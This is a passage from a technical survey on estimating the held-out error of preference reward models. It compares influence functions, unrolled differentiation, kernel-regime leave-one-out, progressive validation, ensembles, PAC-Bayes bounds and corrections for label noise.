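The last problem is that the formulas have to invert the Hessian. A network's Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. A Hessian with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse, and a Newton step along a direction of negative curvature moves towards a maximum of the loss. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the diagonal so that the inverse exists. But damping also penalises movement away from the trained weights, so the result no longer describes an unpenalised refit. Size is also an obstacle, because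 the Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries.

### How far an influence function can lower a margin

To estimate held-out error with influence functions, the developer needs each pair's effect on its own margin. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to all the weights, the left-out margin is approximately m + ℓ′a, as for a logistic probe, but with a = gᵀA⁻¹g. Researchers often replace the exact Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, the sum of ℓ″ggᵀ over the pairs, and add damping.

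This replacement limits the correction. Pair i contributes ℓ″ggᵀ to A, so its leverage ℓ″a must be below 1 and a must be below 1/ℓ″. The margin can therefore fall by at most

(1 − p)/ℓ″ = (1 − p)/(p(1 − p)) = 1/p.

For a training margin of 4, the influence version can subtract at most 1.02, so the estimated left-out margin is at least 2.98. The estimate stays positive for any pair with a training margin above 1.28. If every training pair has a margin above 1.28, the influence version therefore estimates 100% accuracy, even if the network has memorised every pair.

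The Newton version has no such limit because it also divides by one minus the leverage, but this division makes it very sensitive to the leverage. A pair with a training margin of 4 has a left-out margin of about −0.1 if its leverage is 0.8, and −5.2 if its leverage is 0.9. Approximations to the curvature of a large network are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish those two leverages.

Most published tests of influence functions measure how well they predict the change in loss on a separate test example when one training example is removed, not how well they estimate held-out error. The tests usually report correlations, which don't change if every prediction is half as large as it should be. A high correlation can show that the method identifies the important examples, but not that it can estimate an error rate.

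### The fragility experiments

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran an early series of such tests in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, comparing influence estimates with the results of removing a training example and continuing to train from the fitted weights.

The smallest network had one hidden layer of five units and classified irises from flower measurements. Its exact Hessian could be inverted, which ruled out errors from approximating the inverse. With weight decay, a squared-norm penalty, the Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it.

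On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 weights, but only 0.22 for ResNet-50. Both networks used weight decay, but weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without.

The correlations also depended on which test and training images were used. For the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues found correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, even when they considered only the training images with the highest influence scores. The correlations were much weaker for training images with lower scores. An error estimate averages over all training examples, so it can't rely on the most influential ones alone.

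On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images Basu and colleagues tried. The retraining results were themselves unreliable. After two more passes over all the training images, the original network's loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the experiments. They attribute part of the fragility to how the evaluation was designed, according to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025).

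### Which question influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) asked where the disagreement comes from in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divided the difference between an influence estimate and a full retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and retraining from the fitted weights.
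- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the new weights close to the fitted ones.
- The non-convergence gap arises because retraining continues to improve an unfinished network, whichever example is missing.
- The linearisation error comes from using a first-order approximation.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian times a vector only approximately.

They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs. For logistic regression with a penalty, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps made up most of the difference, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In a two-layer transformer trained for ten passes over a text dataset, the non-convergence gap was the largest. A reward model trained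 for one pass is likely to have a large non-convergence gap too.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question fairly accurately. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the result of starting from the fitted network and minimising the sum of three terms:

1. A penalty for changing the network's predictions on the training data.
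2. The loss on the removed example with its sign reversed, so that minimising it makes the network fit that example worse.
3. The damping penalty for moving the weights.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between influence estimates and the change in test loss on MNIST under each definition of removal.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the fitted weights | PBRF |
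|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The PBRF is useful for finding mislabelled or influential examples, because a developer doing this needs only a ranking. It is much less useful for held-out error. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the penalty on changed predictions uses the Bregman divergence

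D(m) = ℓ(m) − ℓ(mₛ) − ℓ′(mₛ)(m − mₛ),

where mₛ is the fitted margin. For the removed pair, subtracting ℓ(m) from D(m) leaves a constant plus (1 − p)m, with p taken at the fitted margin. The objective therefore pushes the pair's margin down with a constant slope of 1 − p. At a fitted margin of 4, the slope is only 0.018. How far the margin falls depends on the damping and on how strongly the other pairs hold the predictions in place. Researchers often choose the damping to make the inversion stable, and it has no particular connection to how the network would rank an unfamiliar pair.

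*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that, in general, one should define the target before judging an approximation to it. For a reward model's held-out error, the target is the network's error on a pair it has never trained on.

### Better curvature, unrolled training and random seeds

Work since 2025 has improved the approximations and explained some of the earlier failures, but it has not produced an estimate of held-out error that takes little compute.

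Hong and colleagues tested whether more accurate curvature improves predictions. They trained multilayer perceptrons small enough to compute the exact Hessian on 1,797 images of digits. For each setting, they removed 100 random halves of the training set and retrained with 50 random seeds, about 5,000 runs. Methods that approximated the Hessian more closely predicted the measured effects of these removals more accurately.

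K-FAC, the tested method that needs the least computation, treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. Near convergence, better approximations improved little on K-FAC. After only ten passes, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for about 72% of the drop in predictive quality from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. This suggests that approximate curvature is riskier for briefly trained networks, but the result comes from tiny networks and may not hold for language models.

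*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduces ASTRA, which starts from an improved version of K-FAC and refines the estimate iteratively. This improved predictions of the effects of removing data, especially on ResNet-9. Such methods reduce the solver error but can't remove the warm-start gap, because they still start from the fitted weights.

Unrolled differentiation does address that gap. It follows the training run step by step and calculates how a small change in one example's weight would have affected the final network. If r is the derivative of the current weights with respect to that change, each gradient step updates it to

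r ← (I − ηH)r + ηg,

where η is the step size, H is the Hessian of the current batch's average loss and g is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, which is zero if the example is not in the batch. The method needs neither convergence nor an inverse Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC, a method from 2025, computes this derivative exactly once the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that training must be smooth enough for the derivative to be informative, so the accuracy of the predictions depends on the training recipe.

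Even an exact derivative can give the wrong left-out prediction for a memorised pair. Suppose gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 fits a pair with label 1, and the pair's difference vector has length 1 and is orthogonal to all the others. The true left-out prediction for this pair is 0.

| Steps | Fitted value | Left-out prediction from the exact derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
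| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.9997 |

After five steps, the probe's fit to the pair still depends on the pair's weight in the objective, and the derivative with respect to that weight gives a reasonable prediction. After 100 steps, the probe would have fitted the pair almost as well at a lower weight, so the derivative is nearly zero. Unrolled differentiation is therefore more promising for a reward model trained for one pass over the data than for one trained until it fits every pair.

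Unrolling also saves no compute over retraining n times. One forward calculation gives the effect of removing a single pair, while one backward calculation gives the effects of all pairs on a single prediction. Leave-one-out needs the effect of every pair on its own prediction, so either method takes about n calculations, each as long as a training run. Sindlinger and colleagues left unrolling out of their experiments because it scales poorly to many predictions.

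Randomness in training explains some of the poor correlations in earlier tests. Two runs on the same data give different networks if their starting weights or batches differ, and removing one example often matters less than changing the seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They propose predicting how the distribution of networks over many runs shifts when the training data changes, and show that common methods can approximate this shift well.

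They also prove that if training converges to a local minimum with suitably decreasing step sizes, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof does not require a convex loss, which helps explain why influence functions sometimes work for networks. On a small regression dataset, the correlation between the unrolled derivative and the influence function reached about 90% late in training. However, both are first derivatives, so their agreement does not help with memorised pairs.

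### Leave-one-out in the kernel regime

The shortcuts are best justified for networks that behave almost like linear models. When a network's layers are very wide and the learning rate is small, the weights move so little during training that the gradients of the output hardly change. In this kernel regime, training is equivalent to regression on those gradients, whose inner products form the neural tangent kernel. For squared error, the exact ridge formula applies, with the kernel matrix in place of G = ZZᵀ.

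Bachmann and colleagues used this to compute leave-one-out errors for infinitely wide five-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The error and accuracy followed the test results closely, even with 500 training images, and the match improved as the number grew to 20,000.

They then replaced some of the 20,000 training labels with random ones. To estimate the error on correct labels, they compared each left-out prediction with the image's original label instead of its randomised one. The estimates matched the test error almost perfectly at every noise level. The last-layer formula fails on random labels because those labels have changed the features, whereas in the kernel regime the features do not depend on the labels.

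Leave-one-out error also reproduces double descent, in which test error peaks when a model has just enough features to fit every training label and falls again when it has more. Bachmann and colleagues trained only the top layer of a random network on 5,000 MNIST images from two classes. Test error and leave-one-out error both peaked at a width of about 5,000.

This peak arises because the leave-one-out formula divides each residual by one minus the row's leverage. With no penalty and a kernel matrix of rank n − 1, that divisor is the square of one entry in a unit vector with n entries. These squares average 1/n, but some are much closer to zero, which makes the corresponding left-out residuals very large. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out error at this rank grows in proportion to n if the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix point in random directions.

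Their transfer experiment is closer to how developers build preference probes. They took four networks pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only the top layer of each to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Test accuracy | Leave-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Bachmann and colleagues had expected that features learned from data might make the leave-one-out estimates too optimistic, but the largest difference, for DenseNet161, was in the pessimistic direction. The features were learned on ImageNet, without any CIFAR-10 labels. The experiment therefore supports using leave-one-out for a probe on a frozen network, but it does not test a network whose features were learned from the same labels used to compute the estimate.

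### Linearised and fine-tuned networks

A developer can linearise a network by computing its gradients at the pretrained weights and keeping them fixed. For a preference pair, the difference vector is the gradient of option A's score minus the gradient of option B's. All the earlier formulas then apply, including the block formula for pairs that share a prompt. However, they estimate the error of the linearised model, which generally differs from the model that fine-tuning produces.

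Wei and colleagues measured the difference on images. The table shows the share of test images that each model classified wrongly.

| Dataset and network | Last layer only | Linearised network | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

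The linearised networks came much closer to full fine-tuning than a new last layer did, but their error rates were still 19% to 56% higher than the fine-tuned networks'. Even a perfect leave-one-out estimate for the linearised CIFAR-100 network would be 19.0%, but the fine-tuned network's error was 15.9%.

The difference was 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.0 on Food-101, so no fixed correction can account for it. The linearised error also isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. Fine-tuning helped in all four of these cases, but preference labels are much noisier than image labels, and a network that memorises noise could do worse than its linearised version.

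Memory is a practical limit. Storing the gradients for 5,000 pairs and a billion weights takes 10 terabytes in 16-bit precision, although the kernel matrix is small. Developers can compress the gradients before taking inner products, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for their influence estimates. A linearised estimate may be worth this effort as a rough guide before fine-tuning, but not as a replacement for measuring the finished reward model's accuracy.

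### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune a language model by training low-rank adapters instead of all its weights. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a product BC, where B has r columns and C has r rows, for a small rank r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536.

Training an adapter involves fewer weights, so the curvature is easier to handle and repeated training runs need less memory. But the adapter changes the hidden states, so the final features still depend on the training pairs, and the last-layer formula has the same leak as before.

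The minimum isn't unique either. Doubling B and halving C leaves their product unchanged, so the loss has flat directions and its Hessian is singular. A squared-norm penalty on both matrices rules out this rescaling, but if the rank is 2 or more, the matrices can still be rotated. Replacing B with BQ and C with QᵀC, for any orthogonal matrix Q, changes neither the product nor the penalty.

Adapters can still be closer to the linear case if training changes the network only slightly. Freezing C and training only B removes the rescaling and rotation, because the adapter's contribution to its layer is then linear in the trainable weights. The later layers are still nonlinear, so the score is only approximately linear in B unless the adapter is in the last layer.

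A developer can check whether the approximation is good enough before relying on it:

1. Compute the gradients of the margins with respect to the adapter weights at the start of training.
2. Fit the linearised model to the training pairs, with a penalty chosen by leave-one-out.
3. Train the adapter normally on the same pairs.
4. Compare the two models' margins on a few hundred unlabelled pairs from new prompts.

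If the margins nearly agree, the leave-one-out error of the linearised model is a reasonable estimate for the adapter. The comparison needs no new preference labels, but it must use pairs outside the training set, because two models that have memorised the same pairs will agree on them even if they differ on other pairs.

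## Cheap error estimates that work during deep training

When a developer trains a whole network in a single pass over the preference pairs, the training log already contains an estimate of held-out error. The training code scores each pair before it updates the weights on that pair, so the score comes from a model that has not yet been trained on it. Averaging the losses from these scores is called progressive validation. It doesn't require fixed features, a unique minimum or an inverse Hessian, so it avoids the problems that make the leave-one-out formulas fail for deep networks.

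### Progressive validation

*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) describes a method that uses a training set and m test examples. The method trains a model on the training set and tests it on the first test example. It then adds that example to the training set, updates the model, tests it on the second example, and so on. The error estimate is the share of the m predictions that are wrong.

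They prove that this estimate has the same guarantee as an ordinary test set of m examples. The probability that it is too high by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²), and the same bound holds for it being too low by more than ε. The m results are not independent, because each model has learned from the earlier test examples. But each example is independent of the model that predicts it, so the gap between the result and that model's true error averages zero, whatever the earlier results were. The gaps are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add as in independent tests.

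The proof assumes nothing about the learning algorithm, so it also covers a deep network that takes one gradient step at a time. With batches, the model scores every pair in a batch before it updates on any of them, so all of the scores count toward the error estimate.

Unlike the examples in a test set, those used for progressive validation also train the model. In a simulation where one of many true-or-false features determined the label, Blum and colleagues trained on 5 examples and then used 10 more for progressive validation. This produced a better model and a better error estimate than training on 9 examples and testing on a separate set of 10.

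The guarantee applies to a model that picks one of the m successive models at random for each prediction, so its error is the average of theirs. Developers normally deploy the last model instead, which is usually better than the early ones. Suppose accuracy after t pairs is 72% minus 22 points times e^(−t/2,000), so it starts at 50% and levels off at 72%. Over a pass of 20,000 pairs, the running average is 69.8%, which is 2.2 points below the final model's accuracy.

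The remedy is to average only over a window at the end of training. In this example, the average over the last 2,000 pairs differs from the final accuracy by less than a hundredth of a point. Its standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/2,000), or 1.0 point, so a 95% interval is about plus or minus 2 points. The theorem still applies, with the first 18,000 pairs as the training set, and guarantees plus or minus 3 points at the same confidence. Lengthening the window from 500 pairs to 8,000 reduces the standard error from 2 points to 0.5, but includes older models. Many developers lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, which helps because the weights then barely change within the window.

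Recording the two scores for each pair is safer than recording the training loss, which may not be the log loss. Lambert describes a loss from Llama 2, a 2023 language model, that subtracts a margin from the score difference, with a larger margin when annotators had a stronger preference. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can also make the recorded scores worse than the finished model's. To avoid this, the developer can score the pairs in the final window again without dropout, just before each update. Scoring takes about a third of the compute of a full training step, so doing this for a tenth of the pairs adds about 3% to the run's compute.

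### When the recorded losses are no longer held-out losses

In a second epoch, the model has already trained on every pair, so the recorded loss becomes a training loss. If that loss drops suddenly at the start of the second epoch, the model has probably memorised pairs from the first, and the drop doesn't measure its error on new pairs.

Pairs that share a prompt cause a milder version of the same problem within one epoch. According to Lambert, annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling these pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit. With six pairs per prompt in random order, when the model reaches a pair in the last tenth of the run, it has already trained on an average of 4.75 of the other five pairs from the same prompt, so almost no pair there tests it on a new prompt. The usual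 remedy is to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. This also fixes progressive validation, because the model scores all of them before it trains on any.

The order of the data also matters, because if the pairs are not in random order, the final window estimates the error on whatever kind of pair comes last. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from Cohere, describes a reward model trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples relabelled by an ensemble of reward models, then on about 350,000 high-quality samples. A window at the end of the first stage would mainly measure agreement with the ensemble, while one at the end of the second would provide little information about the error on kinds of prompt that appear only in the first.

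Tuning on the same stream brings back selection bias. *RLBFF* (2025), for example, searches three learning rates for each reward model. If the three runs were equally good, the best final window would overstate accuracy by up to 0.85 standard errors on average, or nearly one percentage point with 2,000 pairs. Stopping a run when its recent accuracy looks best has a similar effect, because it favours a window whose accuracy is high by chance.

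Changes made during a run don't invalidate the error estimate. For example, a developer can lower the learning rate when the recorded loss stops falling, because the next pair is still independent of everything that led to that decision. The theorem requires only that the developer fix the position of the window in advance.

### How many epochs reward models are trained for

Progressive validation is useful for most Bradley–Terry reward models because they are still usually trained for one epoch. *RLBFF* trains these models for one epoch and cites two 2024 papers that found they overfit after that. *Command A* reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" in a second epoch, which it attributes to memorisation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and found that one epoch worked best.

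Some reward models are exceptions to the practice of training for one epoch. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models and found that more than one epoch can help. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains its reward model with a low-rank adapter and limits training to two epochs to avoid brittle reward patterns. *RLBFF* uses three epochs for generative reward models, which output their judgments as text instead of through a linear head.

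Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose the number of epochs by search, running 24 trials each for a Bradley–Terry model and a regression on ratings, with one or two epochs among the options. The best Bradley–Terry configuration used one epoch and the best regression used two. But the regression's learning rate was only about a fifth as high, so it may have needed more steps. They also scored each trial on 667 held-out pairs, where an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of 1.7 points. That is too noisy to show that one epoch is better than two in general.

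A developer who wants several epochs can still use progressive validation by holding out 2,000 pairs whose prompts don't appear in the rest of the data. After the last epoch, the model scores each held-out pair and then trains on it once. This is the original procedure of Blum and colleagues, with the earlier epochs as the training set. The held-out pairs still contribute to the final model, though less than if they had been in every epoch.

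### Out-of-sample scores from an ensemble

If the developer can afford several training runs, every pair can be a test pair. The method is to train several models on random subsets and score each pair only with the models that did not see it:

1. Group the pairs by prompt.
2. For each of M models, draw a random half of the prompts and train on their pairs with a new random seed.
3. For each pair, take the models whose half did not include its prompt, and average their margins.
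4. Compute the accuracy or log loss from these averages.

With ten models, about five are available to score each pair, and only about one prompt in a thousand is in all ten halves and so gets no score. The result estimates the error of an averaged ensemble. Averaging the losses in step 3 instead of the margins gives an estimate for a single model.

When each model trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement, its training data omits about 37% of the prompts. Statisticians call the model's scores on those omitted prompts out-of-bag. K-fold cross-validation instead leaves each pair out of exactly one model's training data.

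The table shows how much compute several designs need, not counting a final model trained on all the pairs. The last column assumes that a model trained on all the pairs misranks 30% of new pairs, and that this error falls with more data as slowly as the squared error in the CIFAR-100 experiment by Wei and colleagues.

| Design | Compute, in full training runs | Share of pairs each model sees | Expected error of one model |
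|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves, each scored by the other's model | 1 | 50% | 32.7% |
| Ten random halves | 5 | 50% | 32.7% |
| Five folds | 4 | 80% | 30.8% |
| Ten folds | 9 | 90% | 30.4% |

Training on smaller subsets makes the error estimate too high, by 2.7 points for halves and 0.8 points for five folds, so five folds are better than ten random halves for estimating the error of one model. A developer can also estimate the bias by training on quarters of the data. If the error is 34% with a quarter and 32% with a half, the same proportional fall would give about 30% with all the pairs. That figure may be too low, because improvements usually shrink as the error approaches the level set by label noise.

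Blum and colleagues prove that the k-fold estimate is at least as accurate, on average, as testing on a single fold. With 5,000 independent pairs and five folds, it is at least as accurate as a 1,000-pair test set. The proof uses only the fact that the error of an average is no larger than the average of the errors, so it needs no assumptions about the learning algorithm. For leave-one-out, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate is at least as accurate as a test set of one example, which is nearly useless. For a network whose behaviour is hard to analyse, the guarantee is therefore much stronger with a few large folds than with many tiny ones.

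As with progressive validation, the guarantee applies to a model that picks one of the k fitted models at random for each prediction. Averaging their outputs usually gives a better model, and Blum and colleagues point out that this makes the k-fold error a worse estimate of the averaged model's error. The averaged margins in step 3 reduce this mismatch, though they still come from about half as many models as the full ensemble.

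Low-rank adapters mainly reduce the memory the ensemble needs, because ten adapters can share one frozen copy of the base model. They save less computation. A normal training step computes the scores, the gradients with respect to the activations and the gradients with respect to the weights. Each takes a similar amount of computation, and an adapter avoids most of the third but not the first two. The estimate then describes an adapter trained on part of the data, which may differ from a fully fine-tuned model.

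Freezing the lower layers saves more compute. If only the top quarter of the layers train, the developer can run the other three quarters once and reuse the stored outputs for all ten models. Each further run takes about a quarter of the normal compute. For 5,000 pairs with 500 tokens per reply and 4,096 dimensions, the stored outputs take up about 41 gigabytes in 16-bit precision. If only a nonlinear head trains, storing one vector per reply is enough and the runs take seconds. For a linear head, the leave-one-out formulas make the ensemble unnecessary.

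If the frozen part that the models share was trained on the pairs, the estimate will have the same leak as the last-layer formula.

### Disagreement between two trained models

Two models trained with different random seeds rank some pairs differently. Counting these disagreements on new pairs requires no labels, and under one condition their rate equals the test error.

For a given pair, let q be the share of all possible training runs that produce a model preferring A. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If a judge chooses A with probability P, the average error of the models on this pair is

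q(1 − P) + (1 − q)P.

The condition is that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that among all pairs with the same q, judges choose A in a share q of cases. For example, where 80% of the runs prefer A, judges must also choose A 80% of the time. Averaged over those pairs, q can then replace P, and the error becomes 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement. The condition applies to the votes of many models, not to the probabilities that one model computes from its margins.

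Preference labels break the calibration condition because annotators disagree. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer A in every pair, and training always produces a model that picks A. The models' predictions are then identical, but they differ from 35% of the labels. Calibration would require 35% of the training runs to produce a model that picks B.

The disagreement between two training runs can match the error of a worse model and underestimate the error of a better one. Suppose 65% of annotators prefer response A, and each run copies the choice of one random annotator for each pair. Two runs then disagree 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 45.5%, of the time, and each run's error against a random annotator's label is also 45.5%. If training instead averages away the annotators' noise, every run picks A, so the error falls to 35% and the disagreement falls to zero.

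Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a large gap between disagreement and error. When they retrained 1.7-billion-parameter models in the same configuration, the new models ordered 15% to 19% of the pairs within prompts differently. Accuracy was 65% to 68%, so the error was about twice the disagreement. The comparison is not exact, because accuracy includes only pairs whose replies had different ratings. The models probably disagree more often on pairs with equal ratings, which would make the gap on the remaining pairs even larger.

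Disagreement does give a lower bound that holds for any labels. When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so

average error = half the disagreement rate + the share of pairs that both get wrong.

If two models disagree on 17% of pairs, their average error is at least 8.5%, because exactly one of them is wrong on each of those pairs. Their average error could also be 33.5%, with both models wrong on another 25% of pairs, and no number of unlabelled pairs would reveal this. The models share their training data, base model and any bias in the labels, so they make many of the same mistakes.

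The formula can save a few labels. The two models' average error is exactly one half on the pairs where they disagree, so the developer needs labels only for pairs where they agree. With the figures above, labeling 500 of those pairs gives a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.9 points for 500 randomly chosen pairs, equivalent to saving about a fifth of the labels. Training the second model usually costs far more than those labels. If a second model already exists, its disagreements with the first are more useful for showing which prompts give unstable rankings than for estimating error.

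### PAC-Bayes bounds

A different approach is to prove an upper limit on held-out error from the training error. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, give such a bound for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It uses two probability distributions over the weights. The prior P must be fixed before anyone looks at the training data, while the posterior Q can depend on the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

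average held-out loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ))/(2(n − 1))].

Both averages are over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, so the bound applies to the share of pairs ranked wrongly but not to the log loss. The examples must also be independent, and steps from the same solution usually aren't.

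The guarantee covers every posterior, however the developer found it, and lets the developer train on all the data. Its weakness is the size of the divergence. A deployed reward model has one fixed set of weights, φ, so Song and colleagues replace the divergence with log(1/P(φ)). Under a continuous prior, any single set of weights has probability zero, so the bound is infinite. Under a uniform prior over a billion 16-bit weights, log(1/P(φ)) is finite but equals 1.1 × 10¹⁰. Even with 800,000 labelled steps, the bound then adds 83 to a loss that cannot exceed 1.

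Song and colleagues use the bound to analyse how a reward model's errors affect the choice among candidate solutions, not to calculate an error rate. Their search method needs some indication of how well the reward model generalises, but they cannot observe the generalisation error while the model is in use, so they use the sparsity of the model's parameters instead.

Bounds can be informative for smaller models. In *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, a summary of his research, Langford states that his thesis showed a PAC-Bayes bound could be practical for neural networks. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights is one way to get a finite bound, which then applies to the noisy model. If P and Q both have variance s² in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². More noise lowers the divergence but raises the training error.

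Even a small test set is hard to beat. With 500 test pairs, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than 5.5 percentage points. A PAC-Bayes bound on 5,000 training pairs gives an equally small margin only if the divergence between posterior and prior is at most 18. With a uniform prior over finitely many models, that means choosing one model from only about 100 million candidates, which is fewer than the number of values two 16-bit weights can represent.

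A bound is a poor way to choose the penalty λ because its looseness changes with λ. A larger penalty keeps the weights closer to the prior, which reduces the divergence and tightens the bound even when the model predicts less well. Suppose that, with 5,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, a weak penalty gives a training error of 25%, a divergence of 2,000 and a true error of 32%, while a stronger penalty gives a training error of 33%, a divergence of 200 and a true error of 35%. The bound is 70% for the weak penalty and 48% for the stronger one, so choosing by the bound would select the stronger penalty even though its true error is higher.

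## Label noise and the shift to new replies

The estimates above measure how often a reward model disagrees with recorded labels on pairs like the training pairs. Some of those labels are wrong, so the measured error is usually higher than the rate at which the model prefers the worse reply. The estimates also don't cover replies from a policy trained against the reward model, where the error can be much higher.

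### Labels that flip at random

Suppose each label has a probability ε of naming the wrong reply, whatever the pair and whatever the model predicts. Let e be the model's true error, the share of pairs on which it prefers the worse reply. The model and the label disagree if the model is right and the label wrong, which has probability ε(1 − e), or if the model is wrong and the label right, which has probability (1 − ε)e. Adding the two gives

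observed error = ε + (1 − 2ε)e.

With ε = 0.2 and a true error of 0.15, the observed error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.29. A reward model that appears to be 71% accurate then picks the better reply 85% of the time, and even a perfect model would appear to be only 80% accurate. The formula applies to a test set, to leave-one-out and to progressive validation, because each tests a model on labels it was not fitted to. It does not apply to training error, because the model has been partly fitted to the flipped labels.

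Random label flips do not change which of two models has the lower expected error, but they shrink the difference between their errors. True errors of 15% and 18% become 29% and 30.8%, so a developer needs nearly three times as many pairs to tell the models apart.

Solving for the true error e gives (observed error − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This estimate is very sensitive to ε. If the observed error is 0.29, the true error is 0.20 when ε is 0.15 and 0.08 when ε is 0.25.

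Label noise can change which of two models has the lower log loss. Since log(1 + e^m) = m + log(1 + e^(−m)), flipping a label adds the pair's margin m to its loss. Random flips at rate ε therefore add ε times the average margin, which penalises confident models most. A model that ranks every pair correctly with a margin of 4 has a log loss of 0.02 on clean labels and 0.82 at ε = 0.2, which is worse than guessing. If its margins were 1.39, the loss would be 0.22 on clean labels and 0.50 on noisy ones. Noisy labels therefore tend to favour a larger λ, which is appropriate when the goal is to predict annotators' labels but not when it is to predict which reply is better.

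### How often annotators agree

Annotator agreement gives a rough estimate of ε, which can't be observed directly. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they make mistakes independently at the same rate ε, their agreement rate is 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). An agreement rate of 80% implies ε ≈ 0.11, and 68% implies ε = 0.20.

In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators approached 80% on 300 randomly chosen preference samples. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated earlier comparisons after three days and chose the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the 95% interval for the label error rate ε runs from about 0.12 to 0.31, which is too wide to correct an error estimate.

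Clearer instructions can reduce the noise. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three annotators judge each example. After the instructions were improved, all three agreed on whether a reply was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator's error rate fell from about 15% to 9%.

Published agreement figures can also look high because of filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. The weighting also treats a disagreement between "slightly better" and "slightly worse" as minor, although the two annotators chose different replies. This kappa therefore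 can't be converted into ε, and held-out error will probably be lower on the filtered pairs than on unfiltered ones.

Agreement between language models is even harder to interpret. In *TaP*, it consistently exceeded 90%, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes and so agree on the wrong label.

### Noise that depends on the pair or the annotator

The formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 73.9% of the time if they had first called one reply much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. A reward model is also likely to make more mistakes on close pairs. If εᵢ and eᵢ are the two error rates for pair i, averaging over pairs gives

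observed error = ε̄ + (1 − 2ε̄)ē − 2 cov(ε, e),

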